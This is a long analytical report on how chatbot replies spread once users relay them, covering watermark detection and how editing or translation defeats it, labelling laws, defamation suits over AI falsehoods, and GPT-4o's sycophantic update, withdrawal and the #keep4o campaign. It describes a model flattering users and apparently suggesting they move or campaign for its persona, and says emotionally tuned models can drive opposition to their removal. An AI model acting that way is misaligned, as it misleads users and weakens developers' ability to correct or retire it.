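Users have passed on less than 1% of the false replies, as few as an excellent filter would let through. But they have passed on an even smaller share of the true ones, so falsehoods make up 8% of what second readers see, compared with about 2% of what the chatbot writes. Someone who sees the chatbot's replies only in other people's posts therefore sees a less accurate sample than its users do.

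Moltbook fits this pattern, since the three screenshots that spread most widely on one subject were all misleading. The evidence that people favour dangerous material is thinner. Startling replies are often just funny, and the conversations people share by link are fairly mild. The AI-generated posts in the X study were more viral but less harmful than other misleading posts.

The people who relay also differ in what they stand to gain. An ordinary user who finds a reply dull or doubtful probably won't pass it on. Someone with a messaging app to sell or a cryptocurrency to promote has a reason to pass it on anyway, or to write such a message themselves if no model will.

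In the example, the 200 replies that are both startling and false lead to 10 of the 12 falsehoods that second readers see. A developer that blocked only those replies would prevent more than 80% of relayed falsehoods by withholding 0.2% of its output. But it would have to recognise them before anybody reacted, and it would still miss the screenshot of a post that never existed.

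## The view that control belongs where the message lands

A platform can remove a screenshot without finding out which model wrote the words, or whether any model did. This is the main appeal of leaving control to the services that carry relayed messages and the people who receive them. A rule against fraud covers text from ChatGPT, from an open-weight model on a laptop and from a person typing, so nobody can avoid the rule by switching models.

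### What the receiving end can see

The people who receive a message often know things that the developer doesn't. The woman who moved house knows why a friendly request for her address is alarming. A reporter who gets dozens of similar tips can tell that something is producing them. Someone a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime knows they didn't commit it, which a classifier can't work out from the wording.

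A platform can also see which messages are spreading and concentrate on those. In the earlier example, where one of 1,000 relayed replies had 400,100 of the 500,000 readers, a platform that reviews posts only once they reach 10,000 readers would review just that one. Removing it immediately would prevent 390,100 exposures, or 78% of the total. This late check is most useful when a filter at the source has missed the one widely read post.

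The example favours platforms, though, because it assumes that a moderator recognises the post as unwanted and that nobody has copied it elsewhere. The other 999 posts, with 100 readers each, also stay up and could still harm someone. No moderator reads AI text pasted into an email, so the recipient has to judge it alone.

Recipients would have an easier job if each copy carried a *provenance mark*, meaning a label, metadata record or statistical watermark showing that the content came from an AI.

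### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates with different probabilities. A statistical watermark shifts those probabilities slightly. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a scheme that uses a secret key and the previous token to split the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The software raises the scores of the green tokens a little before the model chooses. The split changes with every token, so a reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can reconstruct each split and count the green tokens.

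If a text has *T* tokens, *g* of them are green and the green list takes up a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary, the detector calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

This is the surplus of green tokens, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the two lists are equal in size and the watermark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 65%. A reply of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, then has 130 green tokens where a human writer would have about 100. That gives a *z* of 4.2, which fewer than one human text in 50,000 would reach by chance. A post of 20 tokens contains too few token choices for the same 65% share to stand out. It has 13 green tokens instead of ten, which gives a *z* of only 1.3, and about one human post in eight would have at least 13.

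Replacing a token also removes the signal from the next one, because each split depends on the token before. Suppose a user replaces a random third of the tokens in the 200-token reply. A token still carries the tilt only if both it and the one before it are unchanged, which happens (2/3)², or 44%, of the time. The expected share of green tokens falls to about 57% and *z* to 1.9, a score that roughly one human text in 30 would reach. Detecting the watermark with the same confidence as before would require a text five times as long. Translation replaces every token, so it normally destroys a watermark of this kind.

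The watermark survives a screenshot, or even careful retyping, because it lies in the choice of words. Content Credentials, the main industry standard for provenance metadata, instead attaches a signed record of a file's origin to the file itself. A screenshot is a new file that doesn't inherit the record, and text pasted into an email has no file to attach one to. The record can survive repeated forwarding, but only if people forward the original file.

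So the two marks cover different kinds of relaying, and neither covers a user who rewrites a reply before signing it. The watermark also works only if the developer applies it and the recipient can use its detector. Google has built a related scheme, SynthID-Text, into Gemini, but a newspaper that receives a suspicious letter would have to check it separately against every developer's key. Someone who runs an open-weight model can usually leave the watermark out. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text. Detecting one also doesn't help the recipient decide whether the text is true.

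### What platforms promise to do

Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the published rules of 40 popular social media services between April and June 2025. They found that 27 had explicit rules on AI-generated content. Most of the 27 extended their existing bans, such as those on fraud and harassment, to material made with AI, so they judge the post rather than its origin.

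Disclosure rules are patchier and mostly concern pictures. OnlyFans and Pixabay alone required users to disclose all AI-generated content. Six others, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, typically required disclosure for realistic media that viewers could mistake for a real person or event. Their rules would rarely cover a paragraph pasted from a chatbot. X had no disclosure rule for users, though it said it labelled some content itself.

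The study is most useful on platforms that run AI tools of their own. Such a company controls both the model and the place where people post its output, so it could check a reply once when the model writes it and again when the user shares it:

| What the platform states | Number of the 40 platforms |
|---|---|
| It offers its own AI tools | 17 |
| It controls what those tools produce or how users share it | 14 |
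| It has rules for publishing the output on the platform | 10 |
| It labels the output automatically when users share it | 9 |
| It runs a further safety check when users share it | 2 |

The two are LinkedIn and TikTok. TikTok describes a final check when a user decides to post something made with its AI Alive tool to their Story. This is the closest any of the platforms comes to a filter on relaying. The check could consider the user's caption and the size of the audience, which an earlier check can't, though TikTok does not say that it does. Gao and colleagues relied on the platforms' written descriptions without testing their practices, and some platforms may have added checks since mid-2025. Even so, it is striking that so few claimed one, since a company in this position needs no one else's cooperation to add it.

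Platforms must detect AI content before they can label it, and they rely mainly on marks that others have attached. Nine looked for watermarks in metadata or for content credentials, and five used their own classifiers. Gao and colleagues consider such classifiers often inaccurate and biased, and cite research showing that platforms frequently fail to label AI content even when it carries a standard mark. Wrong AI labels are hard to correct, and only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal against them.

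Text sites have found ways to manage without reliably detecting AI writing. Medium lets people post AI-written articles but keeps them out of its recommendations, so failing to detect one does limited damage, and a human-written article flagged by mistake stays online. Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, bans AI-written answers, partly because anyone who wanted one could have already asked a chatbot. When it tested a banner telling users about the ban, moderators received fewer reports of AI-written posts, and how often users posted answers didn't change significantly. Some users may have become better at hiding their use of chatbots, but the result suggests that a reminder at the moment of posting can discourage some relaying.

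No company can impose rules of this kind on a decentralised network. Mastodon consists of independently run servers that set their own policies, and Bluesky lets users choose among moderation services. For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who use these networks. They found that few judgments were simply for or against AI, and that views varied with what the AI was doing and how somebody had introduced it. Users can still act together without a central rule. After Bluesky's developers released Attie, an AI tool for building custom feeds, it soon became the network's second-most-blocked account. However, blocking accounts that are openly run by an AI does not keep out chatbot replies that friends paste into their own posts.

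### What a label does to belief and sharing

If a mark survives, the platform can turn it into a visible label. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested such labels in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them. A "false" label had about three times the effect.

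The drop was about the same whether the headline was true or false, and whether an AI or a person had written it. Participants seemed to assume that an AI had produced the whole article without supervision. That is a reasonable guess for some articles but wrong for others, such as a report that a journalist wrote and a chatbot shortened.

A label that reduces sharing of true and false replies equally lowers the number of relayed falsehoods but not their share. In the earlier example, users passed on 149 replies, of which about 12 were false. If a label cut all sharing by a tenth, they would pass on about 134, of which 11 would be false, so 8% of what reached second readers would still be false. A label reading "false" would be more selective, but somebody would have to check the claim before applying it.

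There are two further reasons to expect less from labels outside an experiment. People who say they wouldn't share a headline haven't actually had the chance to amuse their friends with it. And every participant in a label condition gets the label, whereas a relayed reply often arrives without one. Readers who get used to seeing labels might even take their absence as a sign that a person wrote the text. (Whether a label makes an argument less persuasive is a separate question from whether it makes a headline less believable.)

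### Who has a legal duty to label

Three laws make somebody mark AI output, and they differ most on the person in the middle.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a machine-readable form. *Deployers*, who use an AI system under their own authority, must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. People who use AI for a personal, non-professional activity are not deployers under the Act, so a private person who posts ChatGPT's view of an election has no duty under Article 50, and neither does a friend who reposts it.

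The article applied from 2 August 2026. The European Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market six more months to meet the marking requirement, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed on a deadline of 2 December 2026, which has only just passed. The delay did not affect private users, who had nothing to comply with.

China goes furthest. Its *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Content*, in force since September 2025, require visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and warn readers if they find one. If they find no label but detect other signs of AI, they must mark the post as suspected AI content. People who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool, and nobody may maliciously delete or hide a label. Gao and colleagues describe China as the only country with nationwide rules that cover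 every kind of AI content and its distribution in public online spaces. The duty to declare applies to what users publish through such services, so pasting a reply into a private email seems to fall outside it. It is also hard to see how people could declare AI content they don't recognize, such as unlabelled text they repost.

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio those systems make, and to offer a free tool for detecting the marks. It does not cover text. The legislature delayed the start from January to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from January 2027, including showing users any provenance data that a file carries. These rules do not apply to private individuals who post content.

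| Law | Who must mark or disclose | Duty on a private person who reposts a chatbot's text |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers; professional users, for deepfakes and some text of public interest | None |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users who post | Yes, for public posts |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers, and large platforms from 2027 | None |

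The European and Californian laws require less of a private person than OpenAI's terms do. This is defensible, since a law that made millions of people label every paragraph a chatbot had helped with would be unenforceable and fairly absurd. But it means the legal duty to mark AI text ends when a private person passes the text on, which is when the mark is most easily lost.

Lawmakers have been more willing to hold the person who posts content responsible when the harm is obvious. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual sexual deepfakes, regardless of who made the model. People have had to rely on the much older law of defamation to deal with false statements in text.

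### Four suits and what the reader did next

Defamation law starts with a message's recipients, because a false statement can damage a reputation only through them. The American suits against AI companies are useful to compare because the recipients behaved so differently.

In the earliest of these cases, the first person to read the false claim didn't pass it on. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a gun-rights matter in 2023, and it produced a claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from an advocacy group. Bensinger reports in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?* that the journalist admitted he didn't trust the claim and soon established that it was untrue. Walters sued OpenAI anyway, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025, before any trial. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, two of the court's grounds were that a reasonable reader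 would not have taken the reply as a statement of fact, because OpenAI had warned users that replies may be inaccurate, and that OpenAI had not been negligent, because its expert testified that it led the industry in trying to reduce such errors.

The first of those grounds fits this journalist well, but it would fit badly for a second reader who sees only a pasted sentence or a cropped screenshot and so has had no warning. The Georgia court didn't need to consider such a reader, because the journalist had not passed the claim on.

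In August 2024, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck was campaigning against diversity policies at Harley-Davidson when one of its dealers posted a screenshot on X. It showed Meta's chatbot linking him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck says he was not there. He sued Meta in April 2025, in *Starbuck v. Meta*, and the two sides settled that August. Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI, and they did not disclose whether it paid him. The dealer had chosen to use the reply against Starbuck and showed it to people who had not received it from the chatbot. American law has long held an original publisher liable when others repeat its statement, if it should reasonably have expected the repetition. Because the case settled, no court had to decide whether a developer should expect users to share screenshots.

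Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, lost customers who believed a false claim in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. The claim was that the state's attorney general had sued the company over its sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Google's search box also suggested phrases such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit". One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even after the chief executive had explained that the story was false, according to the complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). These customers did not pass the text on, but they harmed the company by acting on it.

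Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The only significant ruling so far is about procedure. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court. No court has yet decided whether the summaries were defamatory or what Google owes. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of money lost. In the United States, a public figure has to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

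Starbuck has since brought a second suit, over 22 statements that he says Google's AI made about him between August and October 2025. Google does not argue that they are true. In July, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She postponed deciding what effect Google's warnings had, because nothing before her showed which users had seen which warning. She also held that Delaware law does not require a recipient to have believed the statement, unlike the test Google drew from the Walters case. Two people had approached Starbuck about what the AI told them. One asked whether it was true, and the other seemed to believe it.

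Part of the ruling rests on Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI admitted having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could hardly call the AI a habitual liar and then rely on its word. Adams accepted the figure for the time being, because a Delaware plaintiff at this stage need only allege something possible. The figure is close to worthless as evidence, since chatbots easily invent precise numbers and don't normally have access to records of who has asked them what. Google's logs could supply a real count, but it would leave out everyone who heard the statements from somebody else.

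### Telling the company, and telling the town

Notice matters in these cases because it turns a random error into one the company has chosen not to fix or failed to fix. Starbuck says he complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and wrote to its legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements. James Keene, an author whose time in prison inspired the television series *Black Bird*, makes a similar complaint. Keene served 17 months for a marijuana offence, but AI Overviews allegedly described him as serving life for murdering three women, probably because the story also involves a suspected serial killer. World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗* reports that a federal court in Illinois accepted two of Google's arguments for dismissal in September 2026, rejected two others and let him revise his complaint. In the revised complaint, Keene alleges that the false statements continued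 until at least late that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

A German court has gone further than any American one. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for an AI Overview that wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. The court's injunction forbids Google to repeat specific claims about two companies in the same media group, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The order is interim and applies to Google's summaries, not to people who have already read them and told others.

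Those people can do much of the damage. A man named Murray says Google's AI Overview invented sex-crime allegations against him. According to the complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026), strangers questioned him in shops and at petrol stations. The mother of his house cleaners stopped them from going to his home, called him a sex offender and admitted telling others in town that he was one. When he explained that the story was false, many people wouldn't listen or preferred to believe Google. The suit is against Google's parent company, though a person who repeats a defamatory statement can ordinarily be liable for it too.

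American law is much more lenient toward people who repeat something online. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, neither a platform nor a user counts as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. In 2006, the California Supreme Court applied this to a woman who had reposted someone else's article. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that the section does not protect AI companies, because their own models generate the statements. A lawyer for Starbuck takes the same position in Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, which also describes the question as one courts are only beginning to confront.

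If Volokh is right, then the more clearly a false statement comes from the AI company, the more clearly a user who reposts it is passing on information from "another" provider, which is a slightly perverse result. The Harley-Davidson dealer might then be immune from liability for the screenshot, and X almost certainly would be for hosting it, but the woman who told her neighbours about Murray would have no such protection. A user who coaxed the chatbot into making the accusation would have a weaker claim to immunity, because they helped create it. No court has settled how this works for a chatbot's reply, but for now American platforms have little legal reason to remove copies of a false accusation.

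So the injured person usually has to go back to the developer. The musician Ashley MacIsaac learned that a Google AI Overview had called him a convicted sex offender when a First Nation in Canada cancelled his concert because of it in December 2025. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that the First Nation later apologised publicly and that the summary no longer appears. MacIsaac is suing Google for at least $1.5 million, and no judge has yet heard any of his claims.

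A developer that receives such a complaint can't resolve it by blocking one sentence. Starbuck's list includes an invented ex-wife, a shooting, a career in pornography and several sexual assaults, so a filter for any one accusation would have missed the others. OpenAI seems to have blocked a name altogether in the case of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery. By late 2024, users had noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write his name. This stopped the false claim, but it also stopped ChatGPT from making true statements that named him or anyone else called Brian Hood.

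## Whether changing a model changes what people pass on

Blocking a name leaves the rest of a model unchanged, but a developer can also retrain or withdraw the model. If what people pass on depends on the model, their posts should then change too. OpenAI retrained and later withdrew GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model behind most Spiral Personas (mystical characters on whose behalf some users posted on Reddit). These changes are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on relaying, since they altered one factor for many people without a researcher arranging it. They test OpenAI's control over its model more than its output filter, because OpenAI mostly replaced the model instead of blocking particular replies.

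### What OpenAI changed

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. The table combines Wu's dates with those in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. The information about Spiral posts comes from Lopez, and the information about protest comes from Wu.

| Date | OpenAI's change | What people posted |
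|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | Update meant to make GPT-4o more intuitive and collaborative | Spiral posts surge from about the start of April |
| 10 April 2025 | ChatGPT starts to remember past chats | The surge is already under way |
| 24–25 April 2025 | Update that makes GPT-4o flatter users | Spiral posts continue |
| 28–29 April 2025 | Return to the previous version | Accounts posting almost only AI text peak in June and July |
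| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o | First wave of protest; Spiral posts cool during the month |
| 8–12 August 2025 | GPT-4o returns for paying users | Protest continues at a lower level |
| September 2025 | ChatGPT starts switching models during sensitive conversations | Protest revives around this and other changes |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces GPT-4o's removal | Protest rises rapidly |
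| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | Protest peaks, then slowly declines |

The late-April update shows that a developer can change a model's behaviour quickly, and can easily do so by accident. OpenAI had started rewarding the model for replies that users gave a thumbs-up. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had limited *sycophancy* (flattering and agreeing with the user). The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Its other tests looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

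In August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from most accounts without notice. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reversed the decision the next day and that all paying users had the model back by 12 August. Free users did not get it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

The final removal applied only to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers could still use the model through the API, which lets other companies' software connect to it. But Wu reports that four days later OpenAI removed the version closest to ChatGPT's from the API. The most recent fixed version still there dates from November 2024, so someone who rebuilds GPT-4o through the API gets a model from before the Spiral posts began to spread quickly.

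### The rise in April and the cooling in August

Lopez found almost no cases that matched her pattern before January 2025, then a few, then a sudden rise at the start of April. The sycophantic update that many people blamed came out more than three weeks after that rise began. The memory feature also came too late, unless OpenAI had already been testing it on a very large scale, which Lopez doubts. She therefore mainly suspects the update of 27 March.

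Her suspicion fits what happened after the rollback. OpenAI returned to the previous version of GPT-4o, apparently the March one, and Spiral posting continued into the summer. If the extra flattery of late April had been the main cause, fewer new cases should have appeared in May. Memory may still have helped keep the personas going. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

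Lopez thinks the withdrawal on 7 August probably explains the cooling that month, when many users began to write their own comments again and return to their old interests. The timing is suggestive, but she gives no monthly counts, and her method could have produced some of the decline by itself. She found people through their posts, and accounts noticed for being unusually active tend to calm down whatever happens to the model. Her study appeared in September, so anyone whose chatbot "awakened" in August had only a few weeks to become noticeable.

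Other things were changing too. Newspapers had begun to write about chatbots and psychosis, which may have alarmed some users or their families. Moderators were deleting Spiral posts from ordinary forums, which leaves fewer for researchers to find even if people want to post as much as before. Some users had been giving up since the spring, most often after catching the chatbot in a blatant lie. Others had moved their persona to another company's model, often at the chatbot's suggestion, so fewer posts from ChatGPT users need not mean fewer posts overall.

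Still, the withdrawal plausibly had a real effect. Lopez observed that most large models could keep a Spiral Persona going once a user had one, but GPT-4o was nearly the only model that produced them unprompted. Replacing it as the default should therefore prevent many new cases but do less about existing ones. Later evidence roughly fits this. New cases did appear after 7 August, though the phenomenon had cooled. About half of the accounts Lopez followed were still posting Spiral material in March 2026, weeks after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT entirely.

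### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

While Spiral posts were declining, posts objecting to the loss of GPT-4o multiplied under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and about 6% did both. Nearly 59% fitted none of the study's ten categories.

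Only 381 accounts wrote these posts, almost four each on average, and Lai kept automated accounts in the sample. The percentages therefore describe posts by a small, vocal group and can't show how ChatGPT users in general felt.

Wu collected a much larger set, 61,846 original posts using the hashtag, by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts were in 38 languages and had drawn 58 million views. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% complained that nothing else was equivalent. Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts, and the checks on its accuracy are still preliminary.

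The campaign's petition grew fastest when removal was close. It started in April 2025 and had just over 13,000 signatures on 2 February 2026, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Shortly after the removal it had 21,900, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). Roughly two fifths of the signatures were added in the few weeks after 2 February.

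In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) justified the removal partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) converts this to about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users. Lopez had assumed 190 million daily users, which would mean 190,000 people.

The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) rejects the 0.1% figure because it counts free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. The objection is fair. If 5% of users were paying, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice, though that would still be a small minority. But the campaigners were no more careful with Lai's study, which they cited as evidence that users who lose their choice of model are twice as likely to join the resistance. Every post in Lai's sample already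 carried the campaign's hashtag, so the study could not measure who joined. It found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as the others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%).

That finding suggests a motive that has little to do with anything GPT-4o wrote. A paying customer may object to losing a product even if no chatbot encourages them to, and users have since started a petition for another OpenAI model, *Save ChatGPT O3* (2026). Most #keep4o posts may not be relayed messages, since a post counts as one only if the model wrote it.

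### Who wrote the protest messages

The claim that GPT-4o wrote some of the messages goes back to August 2025, when the OpenAI employee known as roon posted about the private messages he was getting. Another X user replied that GPT-4o had not written them, and neither offered evidence beyond how the messages read. Kellogg (2025) reproduces the exchange in *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal*.

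A similar claim circulated in November, but it adds little to the August report. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025) summarises a podcast in which Rune Kvist, who works at AIUC rather than OpenAI, described threatening messages to OpenAI staff, many of which appeared to be AI-generated. The summary gives no count or method. It also attributes the messages to GPT-4o's withdrawal, although paying users still had the model that month. A more likely trigger is a 6 November post, quoted by Wu, in which roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it "dies soon".

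Style is weak evidence of whether GPT-4o drafted its users' messages. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Users Launch Movement to Save Most Sycophantic Version of ChatGPT* quotes a protest post built on the "it's not just this, it's that" pattern that ChatGPT made familiar. A chatbot may have written the post, but people who talk to GPT-4o for hours a day may also pick up its habits. Suppose that 90% of the messages GPT-4o drafts have its recognisable style, and so do 20% of those its devoted users write themselves. If the model drafted half of all the messages, there is an 82% chance that it drafted any given message in that style. If it drafted a tenth of them, the chance is only 33%. The reader's guess therefore depends heavily on how often users have the model draft their messages, which is what the reader is trying to find out.

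OpenAI could check by searching its logs for the text of a message. The search would find replies that users had pasted unchanged, and OpenAI could then see whether the user had asked for a protest letter or the model had proposed one. The search would miss edited messages and any that another company's model wrote. OpenAI would also have a hard time defending a search of customers' private conversations to find out who had helped them complain.

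### One reversal and one refusal

The August protest is good evidence that a developer can't simply correct its model at the source, because OpenAI gave way within a day. OpenAI later said that some paying subscribers had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, developers will find it hardest to withdraw the models that people are most attached to.

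But in February OpenAI removed GPT-4o on the announced date despite a larger protest. Posting was at its highest, the petition had grown by two thirds in a few weeks, and thousands of messages about the model came in during a live interview with Altman. By the removal date, OpenAI had given two weeks' notice, its newer models had settings for warmth, and far fewer people were using GPT-4o. The August campaign therefore delayed the removal by about six months, but OpenAI still made the decision.

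The campaigners also allege that OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions after the announcement so that it would describe the move to a newer model as positive, safe and beneficial. If they are right, #keep4o peaked while GPT-4o was instructed to support the move. That would favour the view that people relay messages for their own reasons.

Posts in the voice of a persona seem to have become rarer when GPT-4o stopped being the default, which supports control at the source. But posts about GPT-4o became much more common each time OpenAI withdrew it. No change to the model could have prevented those posts, though keeping it available could have. The effect of both kinds of post also depended on who received them. Moderators limited how far Spiral posts spread, and OpenAI decided how much weight to give the protest.

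### Testing whether a model asks to be passed on

A fall in posting after a model is withdrawn doesn't show whether the model had urged users to publish or had only written things they wanted to share. Lopez observed some of each. Chatbots often suggested moving a persona to another company's model, and many users had set out to get an "awakened" AI and wanted to show it off.

A controlled test could separate these. Researchers would hold the same long conversations with several models, using simulated users who never mention publishing, and count how often each model suggests that the user post its words, recruit others or campaign on its behalf. They would separately count how often each model agrees to help when the user raises the idea, since drafting a petition on request is only following instructions.

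Such a test would need to be fairly large, because the behaviour is probably rare. Suppose one model suggests posting in 2% of conversations and another in 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A sycophancy test, of the kind OpenAI promised to add after April 2025, can't replace a test of whether a model encourages users to share its output, because a model could constantly flatter its user without ever suggesting that anyone else read the result.

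### The data that would settle it

A Reddit archive could provide better evidence for the rise and fall. Lopez noticed that alchemical symbols, especially the triangle for fire, are a good sign of a Spiral Persona. Counting the posts with that triangle each day from late 2024 to spring 2026 would show whether the rise began before or after memory launched on 10 April and whether it stopped abruptly on 7 August. The archive would need to have saved posts before moderators deleted them.

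OpenAI has the data for a stronger test, because when it withdrew GPT-4o in August, free users lost the model for good and paying users got it back within days. Suppose that in July, 40 in every 100,000 users in each group shared a Spiral text, and that by September the rate was 15 among free users and 30 among paying users. Press coverage and moderation affected both groups, so they could explain the fall of 10 among paying users. The rate fell by 25 among free users, and the extra 15 would be the estimated effect of losing the model.

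Two things complicate the comparison. The keenest free users may have started paying to get GPT-4o back, so OpenAI would have to group people by the plan they had before 7 August. GPT-5 also became the default for paying users, so the change of model would have caused some of their decline too, and the estimate of 15 would be too low.

OpenAI could measure the effect in future models before releasing them. It already gives each candidate model to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. If it also compared how often the two groups copied a reply or created a shared link, it could roughly estimate the chance that a reply is passed on, which is the term in the exposure formula that block rates leave out. It would have to keep that estimate out of training, because rewarding the model for what users liked helped cause April's problem.

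## Whether a relayed message still persuades

The number of relayed replies can be used to estimate how many people might read them, but not how many change their minds. Most experiments on AI persuasion study people who talk to the model directly. People who receive a relayed message read text that someone else has copied or reworded, which probably makes it less convincing, although a familiar sender may make up for some of the loss.

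### Thirteen points in a conversation, one point in eight weeks

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or a model, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

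Compared with that control group, ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, which puts their effect at about 13 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

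Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. When people had a second chance to donate, after about four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss topics the researchers chose, which is not how most people use a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

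The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with only two possible answers, those effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The 13 above is an average movement along a 100-point scale, so it is not comparable with the 21. The covert effect may be small partly because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

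Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open debate. Relaying weakens that reassurance a little, since a person can start an argument by sending a chatbot's reply to a relative who hasn't opened the chatbot.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that nobody has found evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. That is a fair challenge to anyone who expects campaigns to win elections with chatbots. The challenge is weaker for relayed text, because a reader persuaded by a neighbour's message usually doesn't know that a model wrote it.

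### A conversation against a fixed text

A pasted reply can't answer its new reader's objections or try another argument when the first one fails. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how much this reduces persuasion. Across three experiments with 76,977 British adults, most participants discussed a political issue with a model, while some only read a 200-word persuasive message written by one.

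A fixed message written by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more. The message therefore had about two thirds of the conversation's effect. With GPT-4o, the conversation moved people 2.9 points more than the message did.

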